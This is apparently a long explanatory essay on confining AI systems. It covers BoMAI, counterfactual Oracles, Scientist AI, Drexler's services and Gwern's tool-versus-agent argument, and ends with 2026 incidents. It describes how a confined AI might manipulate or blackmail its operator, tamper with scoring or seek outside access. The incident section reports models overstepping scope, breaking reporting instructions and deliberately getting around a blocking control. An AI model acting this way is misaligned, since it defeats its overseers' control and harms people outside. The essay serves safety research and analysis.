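Under the proposal, developers look for a payment that the AI considers about as good as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. They then guarantee that payment as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. If the AI has no other unintended preferences, it should rebel only when its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep their promise. That threshold is about 89% if the AI is 90% sure they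 will keep it, but about 50% if it is only 50% sure, so a reputation for honesty matters as much as the size of the payment.

Some preferences that sound modest are risky to satisfy. Giving an AI a high score takes almost no effort, but a high score that increases its influence over future models could have very serious consequences. Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. In the proposal's two trials of the procedure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and declined both options in the other.

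Giving an AI what it wants in return for cooperation could also make matters worse. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the easy ones, the AI may act almost entirely on the ambitious ones, although it would still have a reason to avoid losing what it was given. An AI that already has most of what it wants may also work less hard, though Redwood Research thinks a little more training could correct this.

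Redwood Research recommends the method mainly for an AI that largely wants to help and could not yet plausibly overpower its developers. It does not expect the method to keep working once an AI is vastly more powerful than humanity.

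## AI designs that gain nothing by leaving

Payments can keep an AI in its domain only if the AI values them more than what it could take by leaving. Some researchers have instead tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by leaving, no matter how powerful it became.

### Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the most detailed design of this kind, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have reason to take over the world if it could, because it could then give itself the maximum reward and stop anyone from interfering. BoMAI's design removes that reason by controlling when rewards arrive and which rewards count.

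BoMAI works in episodes:

1. A human operator sits in a sealed room with BoMAI's computer and starts the episode. The room's only door locks.
2. BoMAI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.
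4. The operator leaves, taking away whatever they have learned. By then, all the rewards for the episode are final.

The computer has no network connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the paper, sketches a room that might meet this standard. The operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers, and types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect a leak, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The operator's job is to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, not to guard the computer.

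At step j of an episode with m steps, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ],

the reward it expects during the rest of that episode. It gives no weight to later episodes. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who has to leave the room first, and the rewards it cares about are final before that happens.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, 40 of them are over, and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.7 for each of the remaining 60. Staying is worth 42 (S in the earlier comparison). Persuading the operator to open the door now is worth 0 (L), even if it would eventually give BoMAI control of every computer on Earth. An attempt to leave would therefore not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed.

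This is an important advantage over deterrence, which weakens as an AI's chance of success rises. A more capable BoMAI would have a better chance of gaining power over the outside world, but that power would be no more useful to it. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would keep doing its task even if it were omniscient and knew how to take control of its own reward.

### What BoMAI believes about its reward

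Whether BoMAI would try to influence the outside world depends on what it believes about how its rewards work, which it has to learn from experience. Suppose it considers two hypotheses. On the first, its reward is the number the operator types. On the second, its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has observed. But if it believed the second, it would think that events after the door opened could still change its reward by changing the stored number, and it would have a reason to influence them.

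More ordinary episodes would not show which hypothesis is true, because both predict the same results. BoMAI's beliefs therefore depend on its prior, the probability it assigned to each hypothesis at the start. The paper's solution is to give BoMAI a prior that favours hypotheses in which the outside world is frozen during an episode.

Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts BoMAI's observations and rewards. The program has a limited memory of ℓ cells for use during an episode, and an unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes. Its starting probability includes the factor

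β^ℓ,

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, a program that needs 20 more cells starts out about a million times less probable, other things being equal.

A program that treats the outside world as frozen can wait until the episode is over to calculate what has happened there. If a program models outside events as affecting the current reward, it has to simulate them in its limited memory during the episode to predict that reward. The 2021 paper also counts a program's internal states as part of its memory, since they could store information too.

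### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a model of the world benign if, roughly, it represents an episode's rewards as independent of any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode could influence. An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in influencing the outside world. The main safety theorem is that

lim P(after some episode, BoMAI always uses a benign model) = 1 as β → 0.

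So whatever probability below 1 developers choose, such as 99.9%, a severe enough memory penalty makes it at least that likely that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models. "Asymptotically" means that the result is about the long run. The number of episodes before the permanent change cannot be predicted from the theorem, and could be ten or ten billion.

The proof has three parts. First, BoMAI's predictions about the results of its own behavior eventually become accurate. Second, by assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true model. Third, if the memory penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it never again chooses a model that needs more memory than the true one, so it chooses only benign models from then on.

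The first part requires BoMAI's hypotheses to include the true model. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues have BoMAI consider an enormous range of computable worlds, which makes the agent impossible to run. The prior must also have finite entropy, so that BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn.

BoMAI also needs a safe way to explore. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions for it. The probability of this is

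min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from such an episode and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so BoMAI relies on the mentor more and more rarely. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better.

A more severe memory penalty reduces the starting probability of the true model if simpler, false models need less memory. The paper's upper limit on exploration then rises, so BoMAI might need its mentor for longer. Developers who want more confidence that BoMAI will eventually be safe may have to accept slower learning.

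The most doubtful assumption is that accurate models need more memory if they aren't benign. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful AI agents in ten simulated environments, including balancing and walking tasks. Agents generally used wider neural networks in environments that took more numbers to describe. An environment described by 3 numbers needed a network 8 units wide, while one described by 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the second environment, also described by 24 numbers, needed 1,600, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. The comparison also does not test whether adding an outside world to a model of a room requires more memory. The paper presents the comparison only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

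### Early behavior and influence over the operator

Before BoMAI settles on benign models, it might believe that outside events could raise its reward. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates it. Elaborate plans for the outside world would require much more knowledge, which BoMAI would have to work out from inside the room. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but less reassuring for a language model that has read about the outside world before its first episode.

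The theorem doesn't apply to current training methods. BoMAI's algorithm is defined to maximise the reward from one episode, but a neural network rewarded one episode at a time may still learn to value something that lasts longer. The theorem assumes that this kind of goal misgeneralisation doesn't happen. Cohen and colleagues hope developers can later add BoMAI's features to a practical system, just as the theory of perfect play in games came before AlphaZero.

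BoMAI would also have reason to influence the operator inside the room. It is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, so its reward depends on correctness only as far as the operator can judge it. One proposed remedy is to have two AI systems in the room argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens before the debate ends. Each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and neither would gain from having power outside the room.

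A more worrying possibility is that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it received a high reward. Whether the harm then happened would not matter to its goal. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Doing nothing would work, but the operator would also have to discard the episode's results. An operator who wants to use an answer has to take some action, and BoMAI's goal gives it no reason to ensure the action is harmless.

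### Oracles and the effects of their answers

Developers could limit an AI to answering questions even without physically isolating it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed this design, called Oracle AI, in their 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. An Oracle can't move money or operate machinery, but people act on what it tells them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show why an AI's incentive to leave matters even if its confinement is otherwise perfect. They imagine an Oracle that would get its highest reward by escaping, and assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If the Oracle can find such an answer, it will give that answer regardless of the question.

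An Oracle could also have reason to influence people without wanting to escape. If it is rewarded for accurate predictions, it benefits from self-fulfilling ones. A forecast that a company's shares will rise, for example, may persuade investors to buy them. An Oracle that cared about its long-term accuracy would also have reason to make the world in general more predictable.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual Oracle. Each time it answers a question, there is a small chance that a mechanism hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If the mechanism doesn't hide the answer, the Oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads it. The reward is

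R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the mechanism hides the answer and 0 if people get to read it. F is the quantity the Oracle has to predict, o is its answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F.

The Oracle cannot gain anything by manipulating its readers, because it can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

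Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. An Oracle that earned reward for published predictions should predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would make the profit 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict 6, and its error fell to zero only when nobody saw its answers.

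The published forecast is therefore wrong in a case like this, but it may still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acts on them. The paper also describes a version of the Oracle that hides its answers only in the imaginary world it uses for planning.

Someone has to be able to check the hidden answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, people must sometimes test the treatment without having seen the Oracle's answer. When an answer is hidden, they also must not ask another Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle might predict that they will, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second Oracle's answer. The Oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one in 100 is hidden, getting 1,000 training examples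 would take about 100,000 questions.

The design removes the reason to manipulate readers, but the Oracle could still benefit from controlling the thing it predicts. Suppose its score is −(F − o)², where F is the outcome and o is its prediction. If F varies unpredictably with a variance of 4, the best possible prediction scores −4 on average. An Oracle that could fix F in advance would score 0. It cannot fix F through an answer that nobody reads, but it would have reason to try another way. The counterfactual Oracle therefore needs both confinement and an automatic scoring system that it cannot tamper with.

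### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, an Oracle-like system that would have no goals. One part of it generates theories that could explain the data. Another part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. For example, if two equally probable theories put the risk of an accident at 0% and 40%, the answer is 20%.

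Bengio and colleagues identify three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would only estimate probabilities and would have no preference about the effects of its estimates. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, which would make a plan spanning several answers harder to pursue.

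LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montréal in June 2025, does much of the work on Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the system would avoid acquiring goals. Its argument relies on two features of training.

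The first concerns the data. An AI that learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people's aims and opinions, may learn to imitate those aims. Scientist AI's training data would instead record each claim as something a particular person said. The AI would treat "The manufacturer said the product was safe" as a fact to explain, and whether the product was safe as a separate question. The paper specifies what converting the data must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for doing it.

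The other feature is consequence-invariance, which means that training never favours a version of the AI because of what its answers cause. The AI learns to explain a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens after somebody uses an answer can improve its score. Developers may add later events to the data for a future version, but they must not choose between versions by their effects on the world.

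Scientist AI could therefore know that outside resources would be useful without having a reason to get them. More computing power should bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities. If asked whether a second data centre would improve its answers, an honest system should say it probably would. But Scientist AI would not choose its answer in order to get someone to build one.

This depends on training producing the system that its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of getting a dangerous one:

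P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group when possible systems are grouped by how well they do in training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous system is at most one in a billion. If C is a billion, the limit is only one in 1,000. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but does not measure them.

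The argument about R is that serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. If it took 100, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability of getting them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰. But the errors might not be independent, because a single hidden goal could produce all of them. The probability would then be at least as high as that of learning the goal, which might be much higher than 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues reply that training gives no direct reward for such a goal, so it could favour one only by accident. This is a good reason to prefer their method to training that rewards results in the world, but it does not show how often such accidents would happen.

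According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the result is a formal case that rests on assumptions, and the paper proposes experiments to test them. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to choose actions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale.

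### Whether choosing experiments brings goals back

Scientist AI is meant to help scientists decide what to investigate next. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which the AI proposes theories, an additional component suggests experiments that would help to decide between them, and people carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The more information an experiment is expected to provide, the more likely the component is to suggest it. Knowledge-seeking agents maximise much the same quantity, expected information, which gives them a reason to leave.

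A knowledge-seeking agent and a component that scores one experiment at a time differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Only the agent has a use for things that would let it learn more later. If building a telescope would provide no information now but 900 bits next year, the agent might build it, while the component would give the telescope a score of 0.

Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent the component from suggesting outside access. Suppose it can suggest a test on cells that would provide 2 bits of information, a test on mice that would provide 8, or a live connection to hospital records that would provide 990. If the probability of each suggestion is proportional to the information it would provide, the component will suggest the connection 99% of the time. It wouldn't resist if people refused, because it has no plan that depends on their agreement. But if people accepted its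 suggestions automatically, it would get much the same access that a knowledge-seeking agent would seek.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that an AI designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding such plans from the experiments it can consider, and having it reason about a hypothetical world in which its own computations play no part. They would also use another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to reject dangerous or unethical experiments.

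In the 2026 design, separate code takes any actions, and a guardrail checks them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to install a software update. Scientist AI predicts the consequences, and the system allows the update only if the predictions meet safety limits people set beforehand. Developers who wanted to keep the agent in an offline domain could include its leaving among the harms to predict. The guardrail would then restrain the agent from outside, although the agent might still want to leave.

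Goals could return if the separate code repeatedly queried Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some aim, then carried out the answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way, even by accident. A fully automatic laboratory might come close to being such an agent. If its developers rewarded it for discoveries over several years, it would have a reason to build the telescope and to secure whatever else its later experiments might need. An AI that chooses one experiment for people to consider is much less likely to have such a reason than one that manages a whole research programme.

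### How the designs compare

The three designs remove the reason to leave at different points in the argument for leaving.

| Design | What earns reward | Period that counts | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The operator's ratings | One episode, which ends before the door opens | Premise 2, that outside resources would advance the goal |
| Counterfactual Oracle | The accuracy of an answer that nobody reads | One question, until the system can score the answer | Premise 2, as long as answers are its only influence on the world |
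| Scientist AI | Explaining a fixed set of data, in training only | None after training | Premise 4, that the AI chooses actions to advance a goal |

For BoMAI, premise 2 must be false and BoMAI must also believe that it is false, which is why so much of the proof concerns its prior. Scientist AI does not need a mistaken or restricted view of what outside resources could do, since it is not supposed to act on that knowledge. Its safety depends much more on whether training succeeds.

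The designs would also respond differently if the barrier failed while they were working. Suppose a fault connected BoMAI's computer to the internet in the middle of an episode, with the door still closed. Outside computers might help it write a better answer before the operator gave the next reward. In the earlier example, if that raised its expected reward from 0.7 to 0.9 for each of the 60 remaining steps, the total would rise from 42 to 54. BoMAI's acceptance of confinement therefore depends partly on the room keeping outside power out of reach until the episode ends, when BoMAI no longer has a use for it.

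The same fault would let a counterfactual Oracle influence the events it had to predict or the system that scored it. Scientist AI's predictor should behave as before, because a network connection would not give it a goal. Separate code that used its predictions to run experiments might behave very differently, depending on what that code rewarded and how far ahead it planned.

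## How useful a confined AI would be

The designs that give an AI the least reason to leave are also of little use to its operators. A counterfactual Oracle, for example, earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Critics suspect that any AI restricted enough to be content offline would be too limited to be useful.

### The proof-only machine

Yudkowsky develops this objection as a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob compares it with a "Genie", an AI that acts in the world. He worries about AI systems built by other people. A Genie that worked as intended could stop those systems from becoming dangerous, at least for a while, and he doesn't see how answers alone could do that. An Oracle might answer with the code for a Genie, but then the Oracle would be no easier to make safe than the Genie itself.

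Bob is in effect multiplying the probability that the AI is safe by the probability that a safe AI of that kind could prevent a disaster caused by another AI. If these are 50% and 80% for a Genie, the result is 40%. If they are 51% and 20% for an Oracle, the result is about 10%, and even a perfectly safe Oracle would reach only 20%. This comparison is too harsh on the Oracle if a failed one does little damage, because its developers could then try something else, whereas a failed Genie might itself be the disaster.

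Alice would also seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, tell the AI nothing about people, and limit its answers to a few bits. With one bit, the AI could still tell people which of two policies was more likely to avert an AI disaster. Bob replies that nobody could trust the answer, since an AI with the wrong goals would name whichever policy suited it.

In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance. The AI looks for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for most of mathematics, and passes it to a checking program. The checker outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

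Answering the policy question and checking the proof each produce a single bit, but the AI can lie about a policy. If the checker is sound, the AI cannot get a 1 for a statement that has no proof, so people can trust a 1 whatever the AI wants. The AI can only withhold a proof it could have given. A 0 therefore means very little, because the statement might also be unprovable or too hard for the AI to prove.

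Alice objects that the machine could take mathematics further than people would in 200 years. Bob agrees that some fields would be decades ahead. But he says that researchers at MIRI, where he works on alignment, rarely have a specific theorem that they only need proved. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so the machine would have advanced their field by perhaps a week or a month.

### Letting the machine suggest theorems

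Alice then asks whether the machine could suggest theorems, such as an outline of an AI design with a proof that it has some desirable property. Bob thinks this brings the danger back, because the checker can confirm the proof but not that the theorem covers everything people care about. For example, a theorem that the new AI always suspends itself when told to could be true of an AI that builds a second agent to carry on its work before suspending itself, like the broom in Soares's example. If people trusted the proof and built the design, the confined AI would have changed the outside world without leaving its domain.

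An AI that writes text also has far more possible outputs to choose from than one that only gives a verdict on a chosen theorem. The verdict carries at most 1 bit, while a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 15,600 bits. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone proposing a restricted AI should say exactly how they would use it, because working out the details often shows that the plan is either not very safe or not very useful.

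### What AI did for mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can now judge from experience how useful the machine would be to their field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, ranked by how often papers mention them, were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

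The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate would cost between $100 and $1,000. A confined machine could easily have that much computing power. But about 3,600 problems had no published result, so an AI that wanted to solve as many as possible would still have reason to want more computing power.

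OpenAI's model resembled Alice's machine in that people chose the problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof that a program could check. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because the checker cannot. But OpenAI published papers instead of bare verdicts, and much of the results' value to mathematicians depends on that. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a technique from his own work in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, which a checker's output of 1 would not have shown him.

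In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a faster way to multiply large whole numbers, but its theoretical saving for billion-digit numbers would be less than one part in a trillion. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once people understand the ideas in the proofs.

Understanding the results may require more AI. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra to explain part of it, but no checking program can certify that kind of explanation.

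Good problems may also run short. According to a remark quoted on Willison's weblog, mathematicians are now using up a stock of fruitful open problems that they cannot renew. If so, an AI that only proves the statements people give it will become less useful over time, and its operators will have more reason to let it suggest theorems.

### Usefulness in preventing dangerous AI

None of this refutes Bob, who already granted that the machine could advance parts of mathematics by decades. By "useless" he means that it would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. The October results that Aaronson singles out are about the limits of computation, faster algorithms and quantum computing, and proving any of them would not restrict other developers.

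Some theorems that people could choose in advance are closer to Bob's concern. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that practical operating systems can already come with mathematical proofs of their security. In such cases programmers know they want to prove that a program meets its specification. A proof-only machine could therefore help secure many computers, including those that confine other AI systems. But each proof covers only what the specification mentions, and nobody can yet write a specification for "this AI is safe".

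Cryptography is another area where mathematical work by AI matters outside mathematics. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 having a Claude model look for cryptographic weaknesses, with a prompt asking for "genuinely hard findings". Because that instruction doesn't name a theorem, the model had to decide what was worth finding, which is the kind of work that Bob refuses to trust.

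Bob's standard is also so high that a cure for a common cancer would not meet it. A developer could reasonably run a confined AI for its ordinary benefits, as long as nobody counted those benefits as protection from other people's AI.

### Dividing research among services

Alice and Bob both imagine a single AI that has to be either weak or dangerous. Drexler proposes dividing the work among many specialised services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking a design, and then stops, so it wouldn't need a goal that outlasts the task. Some services develop new ones, so the whole collection can keep improving even though no system in it improves itself. In drug research, one service might propose molecules, another might predict which are toxic and a third might look for mistakes, while people would decide what to test.

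Drexler argues that gathering resources would make such a service worse at its job. Developers want results quickly and cheaply, so they would remove anything that used computing power without helping with the task. He writes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". His argument is convincing when extra resources don't improve the result. But if they do, and developers reward only the result, optimisation could favour a service that acquires them.

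The earlier report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) explains how developers could also restrict what each service knows. They start with an AI that can build better AI systems and ask it for the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Vocabulary, history and plans for the outside world all take up space and aren't needed for learning in general, so the smallest system should lack them. The developers then teach separate copies one narrow subject each and keep track of what they have taught. They can also reset a copy after every task, so that it doesn't build up a picture of the world from its work.

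The result might be a superintelligent theorem prover that knows no human language. It could not deduce one either, because words are accidents of history that do not follow from logic or physics. This makes premise 3 of the argument for leaving false, since the AI would not know there was anything outside to use. Drexler admits that it may be extremely hard to judge what an AI could infer from informal knowledge about the world, and that safe components could form an unsafe system. Some services also need broad knowledge. A good translator has to know about almost everything people write about, so in that case Drexler relies on the task being narrow.

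Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains how services might pass Bob's test by detecting a rogue AI, planning a response and designing defences against it. But these services would need current information about the world, so they could not work in a sealed chamber. Drexler's approach is more useful because it relies much less on confinement. He also considers a single superintelligence in a box unrealistic, because he expects most of the world's AI capability to be outside any one box, where systems of similar ability could check each other.

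Drexler also concedes that services might interact and behave like an agent with its own goals, even if nobody intended it, and that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems. A service that managed a whole research programme for ten years would be close to being an agent. Advanced services would also make it easier to build dangerous agents on purpose, and he expects somebody to do so unless others prevent it.

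### Why agents may do better

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that AI systems that act for themselves will outperform "tools" that only advise people, partly because they are faster. Suppose an AI takes nine days to design a component and people take one day to approve it. If a better AI needs only an hour, approval takes up 96% of the total time, and further improvements in the AI will help little. Operators therefore gain more from removing human approval as the AI improves.

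Gwern's other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an AI has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it picks each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. If it works through a fixed list of temperatures, it might need nearly 1,000. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is pointless. This comparison leaves out the harm an agent could do.

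Many of Gwern's examples wouldn't require an AI to leave an offline domain. They include choosing which part of an image to study and how long to spend on a calculation. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, learned to imitate human players and then became superhuman by playing against itself, all within the game. A confined mathematical AI could have most of these advantages. An AI studying disease would miss more of them, because its most informative next step would often be an experiment.

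*Slate Star Codex* questions why Drexler thinks there would be little pressure to build agents if services are less effective. But *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that people could probably use the methods behind almost any safe AI to build an unsafe agent, so the risk of their doing so is a weak reason to reject tools in particular.

### Pressure on the operators

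Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build, so it applies even if the AI is indifferent to the outside world. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies already make their systems more like agents because it makes business sense and customers want it. Gwern expects regulation and fear of disasters to slow this down in places, "but the pressure will always be there". Drexler similarly argues that the company running an AI service has a use for more resources, even if the service itself does not.

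A company may also gain by widening an AI's domain when everyone else loses. Suppose connecting the AI to a network would earn the company $1 billion but carry a one-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $100 million.

The AI might recommend that it be allowed to act, even if it didn't want this. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only its operator's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act, in which case an honest AI would have to say so.

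Operators are more likely to widen the domain gradually than to open it all at once. For a mathematical AI that later moves into science, the steps might be as follows.

| What the operators allow | What they gain | What no program can check for them |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on a chosen theorem | Knowledge that it is provable | Why the AI failed, if the verdict is 0 |
| The full proof | Ideas they can use elsewhere | Why the AI chose this proof over other valid ones |
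| An explanation in words | Understanding | Whether the explanation is accurate |
| Theorems the AI suggests | New problems and designs | Whether a theorem leaves out something important |
| New papers and data | Work that is up to date | What the AI infers about the world |
| Experiments the AI runs itself | Speed, and facts no library contains | All the effects of an experiment before it happens |

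Human checking may weaken over time. Gwern describes this happening in advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by a human mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click.

Widening the domain can also give a contented AI a reason to leave. If BoMAI's operators connected it to the internet so that it could look up recent papers, outside computers would be as useful to it as if its barrier had failed by accident.

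## Whether trained AI systems keep to the limits they are given

Once a confined AI has a use for something outside, it will stay only if it cannot get out (the inability sense of "accept") or if it respects the limit (the restraint sense). Developers who want restraint have to train for it, and training can give an AI a different goal from the one they wrote down.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

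Goal misgeneralisation, which gave Salib's paperclip-maker the goal of bending metal, can also affect whether an AI keeps to its limits. Suppose developers train an AI on 10,000 research tasks on an isolated machine, and want it to learn the goal "finish the task with what is on this machine". If the machine always holds everything the task requires, an AI that has learned only "finish the task" will behave the same way as one that has learned the intended goal. When a later task needs a file that isn't on the machine, the AI with the intended goal reports that it can't finish, while the other starts looking elsewhere.

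Training could even favour the second AI. If ten of the 10,000 tasks needed an outside file and the developers rewarded finished work without checking where the file came from, ignoring the limit would earn ten extra rewards. Stating the goal more carefully would not fix this unless the developers also changed what they rewarded.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of the general model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit, but this one often kept trying. When it was asked to speed up the training of a small language model and report only on an internal channel, it published its results on a public website. On another problem, it tried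 to obtain other systems' private solutions even after a control had blocked it. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found a problem in one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise, but it did not break out of confinement, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in one of 35 runs, and that investigators found no real-world harm from the incident.

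Anthropic also found four incidents in its own security testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The exercises were supposed to have no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

### Four explanations

These incidents could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What should change the behavior | What it would mean for a confined AI |
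|---|---|---|
| Persistence at an assigned task | A task the AI can finish within the limit, or more weight on the limit | It would look outside when its task required something the domain lacked |
| Failure to remember or weigh an instruction | Reminders, or training to follow instructions over long periods | It might keep to the limit at first and cross it later |
| A mistaken belief that the outside is simulated | Clear evidence that the outside is real | It might leave while trying to obey |
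| A lasting aim to gain resources | None of these reliably | It would have a reason to leave whatever its task |

The developers' and testers' assessments most strongly support the first explanation. AISI concludes that the agent acted as it did to complete the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but in others it overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed specific instructions to leave outsiders alone, so it gave none. The runs are therefore better evidence of how a persistent agent treats unstated limits than of how it treats explicit ones.

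The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell puts more of the responsibility on people. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Her reply is a good one to anyone who thinks the agents had developed their own goals. It is less convincing for OpenAI's model, which had a mathematical or engineering task and clear restrictions. When the model tried to obtain the private solutions, it stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around a control.

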